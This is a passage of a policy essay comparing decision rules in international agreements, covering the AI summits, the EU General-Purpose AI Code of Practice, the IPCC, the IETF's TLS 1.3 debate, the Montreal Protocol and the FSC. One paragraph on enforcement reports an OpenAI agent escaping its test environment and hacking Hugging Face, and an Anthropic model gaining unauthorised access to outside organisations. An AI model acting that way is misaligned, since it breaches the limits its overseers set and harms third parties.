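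In 2011 the CCW considered a broader but weaker agreement on cluster munitions. The US supported a draft that would have banned those made before 1980 while allowing many newer ones. The US argued that the agreement would cover countries that held most of the world's stockpile and had not joined the ban. About fifty countries objected, largely because they thought the draft would make the newer weapons look legitimate. The CCW required consensus, so these more ambitious governments were able to block the draft. This kept the ban's message clear but left the largest owners free to keep weapons that the draft would have made them give up.

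Many of the countries that stayed out of the landmine ban would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW. Their absence might matter more than it did for landmines. A mine that Belgium destroys can't injure anyone, whatever Russia does, but many countries that favour rules on autonomous weapons have few such weapons to give up.

### Whether the AI summits led to stricter texts

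Supporters of modest AI agreements often describe them as a first step. Governments have held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, so there is some evidence about what follows such agreements. None of the summit declarations is legally binding.

| Text | Signatories | US and China | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed | Recognises that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
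| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Only the US signed | Plans work on common thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Only China signed | Supports safe and trustworthy AI in general terms, without thresholds |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Both signed | Supports secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary initiatives, with more on access and development |

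The ministers were more specific at Seoul than at Bletchley. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contained such thresholds. The number of signatories roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, but the texts remained non-binding and their treatment of severe risks weakened.

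It is hard to say whether the wider membership caused this, because the host governments had different priorities and the US changed its AI policy after President Trump took office in January 2025. Modest wording didn't guarantee wide support. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the US did not sign. The UK also refused, partly because it thought the statement didn't address national security enough. The British objection suggests that a vague text can lose members who want more from it.

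New members may also have different safety priorities. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where many participants, particularly from developing countries, worried most about existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Some feared that too much attention to extreme future risks would obscure these harms. A text can therefore cover catastrophic risks less and other dangers more, and a reader who looks only for catastrophic risks will miss the added coverage.

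The summits have had more lasting effects outside the declarations. At Bletchley, governments supported an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and later editions have continued to collect evidence. Several countries also set up institutes to test advanced models. These could help governments write stricter rules, but Tewari and Hickok point out that no independent international institution has the power to check whether countries and companies keep their promises.

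The 2026 Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which is separate from the 2025 summit statement, has only nine governments behind it, but its commitment to shutdown mechanisms is more specific than anything in the New Delhi Declaration. Those governments could now try to recruit others on the same terms, as Downs and his colleagues recommended in 1998. Switzerland is due to host the next large summit in 2027, where governments could return to the thresholds they discussed in Seoul.

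## Independent drafters in place of a negotiated text

A group that keeps getting stuck on wording can appoint a few outside experts to write the text and decide what it says. Companies, governments and campaigners comment on drafts but have no formal veto, because the experts can reject any objection. This goes further than rough consensus, where the chair decides when a debate is over but usually doesn't write the text.

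Participants can still put pressure on the drafters, especially if the text is voluntary and would look like a failure without certain signatures. How strong that pressure is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. In the earlier testing example, member A accepts nothing above 3 when the status quo is 1. Suppose a law already requires testing, and the drafters are writing an optional guide to complying with it. If A rejects the guide, it has to prove its compliance some other way, which it expects to be as burdensome as a 5, so it will sign anything up to 5. But if A thinks nobody will enforce the law, refusing leaves it at 1, and drafters who insist on its signature again can't go above 3.

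### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a guide of this kind. It helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with their capabilities.

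Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, selected the thirteen for their expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). JTC 21's small drafting group, by contrast, came from the committee's existing experts.

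About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including national officials and foreign observers, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They sent 427 replies to an opening consultation and 354 comments on the first draft. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

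EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code in August. They could have rejected it, so the design didn't remove every veto. But the power to reject the whole text is less useful for bargaining over one clause than the power to block each sentence.

The chairs also left a better record than most negotiators do. In the second draft, they added boxes explaining their changes. Under the first draft, for example, the risk report that a company sent to the AI Office had to match the one it used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving any staff research into risks. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked companies to explain their reasoning instead. The boxes refer to "providers" or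 "stakeholders" without naming individual companies.

The chairs evidently wanted agreement, even though they could finish the text without it. They wrote in the same draft that they were "still working to achieve broad agreement" on the Code's structure and principles.

### What changed between the drafts

The final safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is weaker than the second draft on some points and stronger on others.

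| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Every company must examine them | The same | Kept |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Every company must examine it | Company decides whether it is a systemic risk of its model | Weaker |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Required unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one or no evaluator can be found | Similar |
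| Reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Stronger |
| Keeping incident records | At least 12 months | At least five years | Stronger |
| Checking the company's own safety framework | Every six months, as a possible indicator | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt | Weaker |
| Publishing frameworks and model reports | Both, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary | Weaker |

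#### The list of risks

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reported that Google and Microsoft both wanted to move discrimination to the optional list and used identical wording in their lobbying papers. The chairs made this change in the third draft. Civil society groups protested in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the chairs had also left child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures, though both were already outside the main list in the second draft.

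The chairs may have had a legal reason of their own. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so discrimination may not qualify, because much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow, since the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risks. Both readings are defensible. The lobbying papers show what the companies wanted, but not whether the chairs agreed with the legal argument or gave in to them.

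The final text restores part of what the critics lost. Companies must now consider possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then identify which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this process alongside the four risks that every company must examine. A company must therefore consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

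#### Outside evaluators

In the first draft, the chairs asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site. Model providers objected that few qualified evaluators existed and that the clause could become a system of advance approval. Other participants wanted it stricter. The chairs narrowed it in the second draft, mainly to models that might add to the risks already on the market.

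The third draft seems to have been the weakest. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, complained that the draft gave companies "significant space" to avoid outside assessment by relying on their internal expertise or on a comparison with "similarly safe" models. The final text omits the exemption for internal expertise. A company that claims one of the remaining exemptions must justify it in its report to the AI Office.

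The chairs were more demanding about access after release. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. An outside laboratory could use this access to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, which tests on the public version might miss. Companies normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, whereas the second draft had suggested 60 days' notice.

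#### Reports to the regulator and the public

The new incident deadlines give a company two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But the chairs dropped the numerical performance indicators after the second draft, and said in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

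The AI Office gets a nearly complete report on each model, while the public may get only a summary. This is a reasonable way to protect sensitive details if the AI Office has enough staff to read the reports. If it doesn't, researchers and journalists have to review the models with less information.

The Code also contains a promise to stop, like the one in the Seoul commitments. A company may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and the company still sets the criteria. But it has to define measurable risk levels for the four main risks, leave a safety margin and explain its decision to the regulator, none of which Seoul required. The chairs had also wanted, "where possible", to put these levels on a scale that could be compared across companies. The final measure omits this aim, so companies X and Y from the Seoul example could still accept different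 levels of risk.

### Private meetings with the companies

Providers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, nearly half of those invited were American companies, fifteen in all. The other 350 or so organisations attended larger meetings, where they could submit questions through an app and vote for the ones they liked, but couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. The chairs held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft. According to one participant, they said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

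In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said this didn't happen. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend, though there were good reasons to hold them, since the providers knew how their models worked and would have to carry out the measures.

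Some outside groups were unhappy, but in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the chairs' openness and thanked them for the civil society workshop. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but most of them never got into the smaller meetings.

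The last weeks of drafting are the most troubling part of the record. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote at the end of June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, so he was well placed to know, although the article is an argument for a stronger Code. If the account is right, only a few companies saw the latest text after a thousand participants had commented for months.

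The support staff were controversial too. The Commission hired three consultancies to help organise the process, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firms reviewed or summarised written comments. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. A professor of public management told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict. Still, someone who condenses hundreds of comments for thirteen busy experts can influence what those experts notice.

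The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out. Other critics stayed because they feared the minimum requirements would fall further without them. One civil society representative thought the drafters would give the companies less than they wanted, "but enough to get them to sign".

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about twenty other companies signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

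Meta had announced in February, five months before the final text existed, that it would not sign, so its refusal can't have been a response to the final wording, although it may have been an attempt to influence it. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had started to measure the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which made the threat not to sign more powerful. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen seemed keen to reassure companies when the Code came out, saying it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

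Splitting the Code into chapters probably helped. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". If the Code had been a single text, xAI might have rejected the safety measures over a dispute about training data.

The companies also had a practical reason to sign. The Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike, but a company that signs, such as Google, can rely on the Code to show that it complies, while one that doesn't, such as Meta, must show that its own methods are adequate. The research centre CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", but that overstates it. Under the Act, harmonised standards create that presumption, and the chairs wrote in the second draft that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

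The Commission could also have depended less on signatures. The Act allows it to give the Code general validity throughout the EU by a formal decision. If the Commission had said early on that it was prepared to do this, companies that threatened to stay out would have had less leverage.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have another year (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

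*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. The drafters had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might soon cover hundreds of models, which would stretch the same staff much further.

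The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen disclosed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests concerned an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

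*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption excludes such tests. The Code is clearer, because signatories promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including cyberattacks that involve their models. But the Commission's fines are for breaking the Act, so the promise in the Code may not settle the dispute.

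By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to verify what companies report about themselves, such as their evaluation results. Better drafting can't fix the weakness of relying on self-reports, because a company with a badly designed test could file a complete report on time and still be wrong about its model.

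Some of the Code's wording has needed interpretation too. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of the commitment on who manages risk inside a company, to clarify what companies should do first. Independent experts also write "appropriate" when they can't specify an amount, but under the Code a regulator has the power to disagree with a company's reading.

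### A scientific report that governments can't edit

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the scientific report that governments supported at Bletchley. About a hundred experts contribute to it. Some thirty countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate members of a panel that comments on drafts. The independent experts who write the report have "full discretion over its content". They summarise the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities, its risks and how well safeguards work, but don't recommend policies.

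Ireland's nominee recorded a dissent in the interim report of May 2024. He thought the report's language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever people did, and that this might reduce its influence on policymakers. Under a unanimity rule, he could have demanded different wording, but the report instead included both the text and his objection to it.

According to *TIME*, the US declined to back the second full edition, and the writers published it anyway in February 2026. They lost the endorsement of the country with the most important AI companies, but officials there could not make them delete a finding in exchange for US support.

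### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Governments have much more control at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Scientists write its reports, but the panel's 195 member governments must approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend the approval session and can reject changes that contradict the underlying chapters. This makes it hard for governments to insert false statements, but a single government that finds an accurate statement awkward can often get it removed.

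When governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the IPCC's summary on reducing emissions, they deleted almost 75% of its section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an American economist who helped lead the chapter on that subject. He wrote afterwards that the only way to get approval had been to remove text that made any government uncomfortable. Governments also removed material that sorted countries' emissions by income group, which could have affected arguments about who should cut most under the coming Paris climate agreement. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

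The authors disagreed about how bad this was. David Victor, who has also argued for smaller climate agreements, was among those who criticised the deletions in *Science*. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash and two other authors pointed out that the choice of country groups also had political implications. Grouping the same data differently could make a country look more or less responsible.

Berlin was also unusual. A 2016 study by Katharine Mach and colleagues found that government review and approval generally made the panel's summaries longer, by 17 to 53% in recent reports. Summaries shrank when the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. Many of the additions made the text clearer or more relevant to policy, so the study is good evidence that governments do more than delete text, although a longer summary can still leave out an important finding.

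Researchers have also asked whether the panel understates climate risk. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2012 that the panel's temperature projections had been accurate, but that the sea was rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with its best estimate of 2. The following year, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and others argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and they fear accusations of alarmism.

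If they are right, taking the approval power away from governments would solve only part of the problem. For example, the panel's authors left a possible acceleration in ice-sheet flow out of their 2007 sea-level range because scientists didn't know how to model it. The AI report's writers could make similarly cautious choices without any government asking them to.

Line-by-line approval is supposed to give governments a sense of ownership, so that they can't later dismiss the findings in negotiations. It has only partly worked. Governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, but two months later the US, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a UN climate conference from formally welcoming it.

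### Findings and promises

Independent drafting is easier to defend for the AI Safety Report than for a voluntary code, because the report's findings can be correct without US endorsement, while a code has to change what somebody does. The chairs of the Do Not Track group could also settle the wording over members' objections, but advertisers ignored the result. The drafters of the EU Code had the advantage of a law that already applied to the companies. Similar experts writing a pledge for a country with no such law would have to choose between a strict text and the signatures of reluctant developers.

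Using independent drafters makes the text less legitimate, even when the text is strong. Experts can explain how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but whether mass discrimination belongs among the gravest risks is partly a value judgement, and nobody elected the thirteen drafters to make it. Legislators could set the list of risks and leave the tests to experts. The AI Office came close to suggesting this in a note to the second draft. It said the list might belong in its own guidelines because the definition of systemic risk had to be the same for every company, including those that didn't sign.

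The power to choose the drafters also becomes more important when the participants have no veto. The Code's safety drafters asked the Commission to review their chapter regularly, for example every two years. If the Commission wanted weaker rules by then, it could appoint more lenient drafters without having to outvote anyone or wear down an opponent.

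## Decision rules that kept demanding terms

A decision rule can keep the least willing participant from controlling the outcome, even when participants write the text themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) removed a weak form of encryption from its main web protocol and kept it out when American banks objected. Governments have repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, under a rule that gives no single government a veto. In the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from well-managed forests, environmental groups can stop companies from loosening the standard. These are well-known successes, so they are better evidence that such rules can work than of how often they do.

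### Rough consensus in practice

The IETF has no formal members and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that chairs are supposed to examine objections instead of counting supporters. If the group has seriously considered a technical objection and either answered it or decided the problem isn't worth fixing, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy. The chair owes the objector a reasoned explanation, and the objector can appeal.

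Rough consensus can produce results that look strange to anyone used to voting. Suppose a hundred people support a new protocol, and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody addresses the five's objection, there is no consensus. In Resnick's opposite example, an engineer loses an argument among a few experts and recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to complain. If they can't say what was wrong with the experts' answer, the chair can still find rough consensus against them.

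Resnick also rejects deals in which two people each stop objecting to the other's flawed proposal, because both flaws then end up in the standard. He admits that the IETF often falls short of these principles. Chairs sometimes ask participants to hum for or against a proposal and then treat the louder hum as the winner, even though the hum is meant to start a discussion.

### How TLS 1.3 lost an old key exchange

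Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. In older versions, the browser could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's long-term public key, a method called RSA key transport. Anyone with the matching private key could read the traffic. A thief who recorded a bank's traffic from 2015 to 2018 and then stole its private key could decrypt all three years of it.

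TLS 1.3 relies on a different method, the Diffie-Hellman exchange. The server picks a secret number a, and the browser picks a secret number b. They send each other gᵃ and gᵇ, calculated modulo a large prime, and each can then work out gᵃᵇ, which they use to derive the encryption key. An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but has no practical way to find gᵃᵇ. If both sides use new numbers for each connection and then delete them, the exchange provides forward secrecy, which means that someone who later steals the server's long-term key still can't read old traffic.

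Participants at an IETF meeting in March 2014 favoured dropping RSA key transport from TLS 1.3. Salowey, one of the group's chairs, gave everyone on the mailing list until 11 April to raise concerns and confirmed the decision on 26 April. In *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3*, Salowey (2014) had listed the lack of forward secrecy among the method's drawbacks and said that removing the method would make the protocol's security easier to analyse.

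The banks objected two and a half years later. In September 2016, BITS, the technology policy division of an American financial trade association, asked the group to delay the standard. BITS said its parent organisation represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Almost all sent copies of their internal traffic to devices that held the private keys and could look for malware, fraud or stolen data. The companies also had to keep records of some employees' communications for regulators. With forward secrecy, the devices could no longer read the traffic.

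The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) replied "no", saying that the group was trying to build a more secure internet and that the old method had disappeared about a dozen drafts earlier. Objecting that a request came late doesn't address it technically, so this reply alone wouldn't have met Resnick's standard. But Eric Rescorla (2016), in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, asked BITS to describe what it needed without assuming a particular protocol, and the group spent another eighteen months on the problem.

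In July 2017, Green, Droms and colleagues proposed in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* that a server could use the same secret number for every connection, so that a company could give that number to its monitoring devices. Supporters presented this as "harm reduction" in the IETF's *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Network Ops* (2017). They thought companies might otherwise refuse to adopt TLS 1.3, or resort to "some really bad ideas".

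When the group discussed the proposal in Prague that month, the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on monitoring. The room was evenly split, according to Housley (2017), a co-author of the proposal. He wished the chairs had also asked about a version that both the browser and the server would have to accept. Housley and Droms (2017) proposed such a version that October in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*.

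Critics raised new problems at a meeting in London in March 2018. According to the minutes (IETF, 2018), one participant warned that governments might force operators to hand over the keys. Others pointed out that a browser wouldn't know who was reading its traffic, and that nobody had analysed the extension as carefully as TLS 1.3. One participant suggested restricting it to connections between servers inside a data centre. The presenters rejected this because some companies needed to monitor connections from outside, such as those from payment terminals. A supporter asked for a vote, but the chairs instead asked people to hum to show their support, and found no consensus to adopt the proposal.

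Rough consensus helped the strict side in two ways. In 2014, it let the group remove RSA key transport from the draft without everyone's agreement. After that, the banks needed consensus to change the draft. If the draft had still included RSA key transport in 2017, the even split in Prague might well have been enough to keep it.

### The variant from ETSI

Those who wanted monitoring could also turn to another standards body. EFF writes that after the IETF declined to standardise the idea, BITS took it to ETSI, one of the three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. In November 2018, ETSI (2018) announced "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, as a standard created "by industry, for industry". It argued that companies sometimes need to decrypt traffic when they control both ends of a connection, and that eTLS would save them from returning to older, less secure protocols.

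ETSI's version used the static key that the IETF had declined to adopt. In a 2018 statement, the IETF's two security directors complained that using "TLS" in the name would mislead people and that ETSI had earlier said it would not use the term in this way. The March 2019 edition of ETSI's *Middlebox Security Protocol* changed the name to "Enterprise Transport Security", but ETSI didn't withdraw the standard.

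Ordinary browsers could connect to servers that used ETSI's variant, so it also affected people who had never chosen it. In *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, Gillmor proposed that browsers and similar software refuse such connections. Browser makers could then have enforced the IETF's decision against a standard the IETF had no power to stop.

The strict version is widely used on the public web. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) found 576,464 popular websites using TLS 1.3 and 70,395 using TLS 1.2, and described forward secrecy as "effectively universal" among them. But a survey of public websites can't measure what banks do inside their own networks.

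Some of the banks may now have roughly what they asked for. *Now Available*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, announces a guide to monitoring traffic inside a company's data centre while using TLS 1.3. The keywords of the guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025), include "passive decryption" and "bounded lifetime", which refers to keys that a server reuses for a limited time. The guide supports the critics' claim that companies could manage without a weaker standard for everyone. It also suggests that the banks had a real problem, since a government agency later worked with companies to solve it.

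A more recent dispute reflects less well on rough consensus. The TLS group has been considering a document on using ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, without a traditional method alongside it. Many websites already use a hybrid of the two, so an attacker would have to break both. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued that dropping the traditional method makes little sense because the hybrid adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. Dukhovni (2026) replied in the same thread that the document would only explain how to use ML-KEM alone, not recommend it.

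After a first round of final comments in late 2025, the chairs found no consensus, although the largest group of participants wanted to publish the document unchanged. In July 2026, after two more rounds and several appeals, Salowey declared rough consensus. The chairs had respected the objections at first, but later moved ahead with an option that critics considered less safe while some people still objected. Lee's message also told readers when "the vote" would close, the same misunderstanding that Resnick had complained about twelve years earlier.

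### Tightening the ozone treaty

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 expected the science to change, so they made its limits fairly easy to adjust. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, governments must first make every effort to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote "as a last resort". According to the text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the adjustment binds all parties. It normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice. A government that voted against the adjustment must still comply, although it can eventually withdraw from the treaty.

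They also made one of the original cuts hard to cancel. The 1987 terms, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, from 1986 levels. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Only governments that opposed the cut therefore needed to win a vote.

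In practice, the limits became much stricter. The table shows the final target for CFCs in developed countries. Developing countries had more time, and there were exceptions for essential uses.

| Decision | Target for CFCs |
|---|---|
| Original treaty, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

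UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further changes in 1995 and 1997, some of them small. For example, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that governments lowered one figure from 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a common replacement for CFCs.

The procedure saved about 17 months at the London meeting. Governments adopted the adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Governments also adopted an amendment at the meeting to bring new chemicals under the treaty. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, and this one didn't come into force until August 1992.

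#### A vote that nobody seems to have used

Governments appear never to have voted on an adjustment, and legal scholars generally say that every one passed by consensus. But a voting rule can influence a negotiation even if no one uses it, because each government knows that a vote could follow if the talks fail.

In the earlier example with members A to E, A can hold the text to a 3 under unanimity, but the others can impose a 7 if four votes out of five bind everyone. A would then rather accept a 6 with an extra year to comply than lose a vote, and the others may offer this to avoid a fight. The record would show that all five agreed to a 6, and a historian who looked only for votes and found none might conclude that the voting rule made no difference.

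The rule's influence is hard to prove because governments might have agreed anyway. Companies were developing substitutes, and the evidence of damage to the ozone layer was getting stronger. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them.

Another negotiation under the same treaty offers a partial comparison. From 2009, some governments proposed an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but don't harm the ozone layer. India and several Gulf states were among those that resisted formal talks, which didn't begin until 2015. Amendments can also pass by a two-thirds vote, but supporters didn't force a vote. Outvoting India would have achieved little, because India could have declined to ratify. Voting is a more serious threat when the losing side has to comply. The cases also differ because hot countries worried about the cost and safety of new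 air-conditioning chemicals.

#### Protection for groups of countries

Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. A few rich countries that used a lot of CFCs could therefore block an adjustment together. The London Amendment, published by UNEP, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties.

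If 140 developing countries and 50 others voted, an adjustment could win 86% of the votes and still fail because only 24 of the 50 others supported it. The rule gave each group a veto without giving one to any single government. This probably made binding votes easier for developing countries to accept, since rich countries could not impose new limits on them by acting together. It also means the threat of a vote works only against a country without much support in its own group.

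### Three chambers in the Forest Stewardship Council

Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio summit. Companies that follow its standards can put its label on their wood and paper. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Companies at first had only a quarter of the votes, but since 1996 each chamber has held a third. Within each chamber, votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones.

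A proposal at the FSC's general assembly needs majority support in every chamber. Suppose forestry companies want to allow more logging near rivers, and they win 90% of the economic chamber, 60% of the social chamber and 40% of the environmental chamber. The proposal fails, despite averaging 63% support. The economic chamber could likewise block a ban on logging near rivers by a narrow majority, even if the other two chambers supported it by 95% and 90%. The rule favours the existing standard, so much depended on the founders starting with a fairly strict one.

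The rule on plantations tested this arrangement. The FSC would not normally certify a plantation created by clearing natural forest after November 1994, though it made an exception for managers who weren't responsible for the clearance. The cutoff date excluded more and more companies, particularly in the tropics, but nobody could change it without the environmental chamber's agreement, and it lasted for nearly three decades.

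In 2022, members in all three chambers agreed to move the date to the end of 2020. In return, companies responsible for clearing forest between the two dates must repair or compensate for the damage before they can get a certificate. Some campaigners saw this as a reward for past destruction, while others thought it would restore forests that the old rule had merely excluded. Companies had to offer something substantial to get the rule changed, which they might not have needed to do under an ordinary majority vote.

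#### A comparison with the industry's programme

The American Forest & Paper Association, a US industry group, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a rival to the FSC in the mid-1990s. Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020), in *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, found that both programmes became more prescriptive, the FSC by more, a pattern they call "upwardly divergent". On this evidence, competition did not force the FSC to lower its standards to match an easier rival.

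They also distinguish how detailed a rule is from how much it costs companies. The FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may even have benefited them. For example, training loggers might pay for itself by reducing accidents, whereas protecting a wider strip of trees along a river leaves less timber to sell. Someone who compared only the length of the two standards could miss this difference.

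This fits the idea that environmental members used their power to keep the FSC demanding, but its standards may also be strict because activists who wanted strict forestry founded it. They might have written similar standards under several different voting rules. The SFI's board now also divides its seats equally among environmental, social and economic representatives, so equal seats evidently don't guarantee equally costly standards. It may matter more whether campaign groups can join freely and choose their own representatives, as they can in the FSC.

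#### Strict rules with few people to check them

The management scholars Sandra Moog, André Spicer and Steffen Böhm assessed the FSC much less positively in 2015. They accepted that it had brought different interests together to write new standards, but concluded that it had neither transformed commercial forestry nor stopped tropical deforestation. They blamed market pressure and the difference in resources between companies and campaign groups. Companies that disliked the FSC could use other labels, including those in an international network that the SFI had joined.

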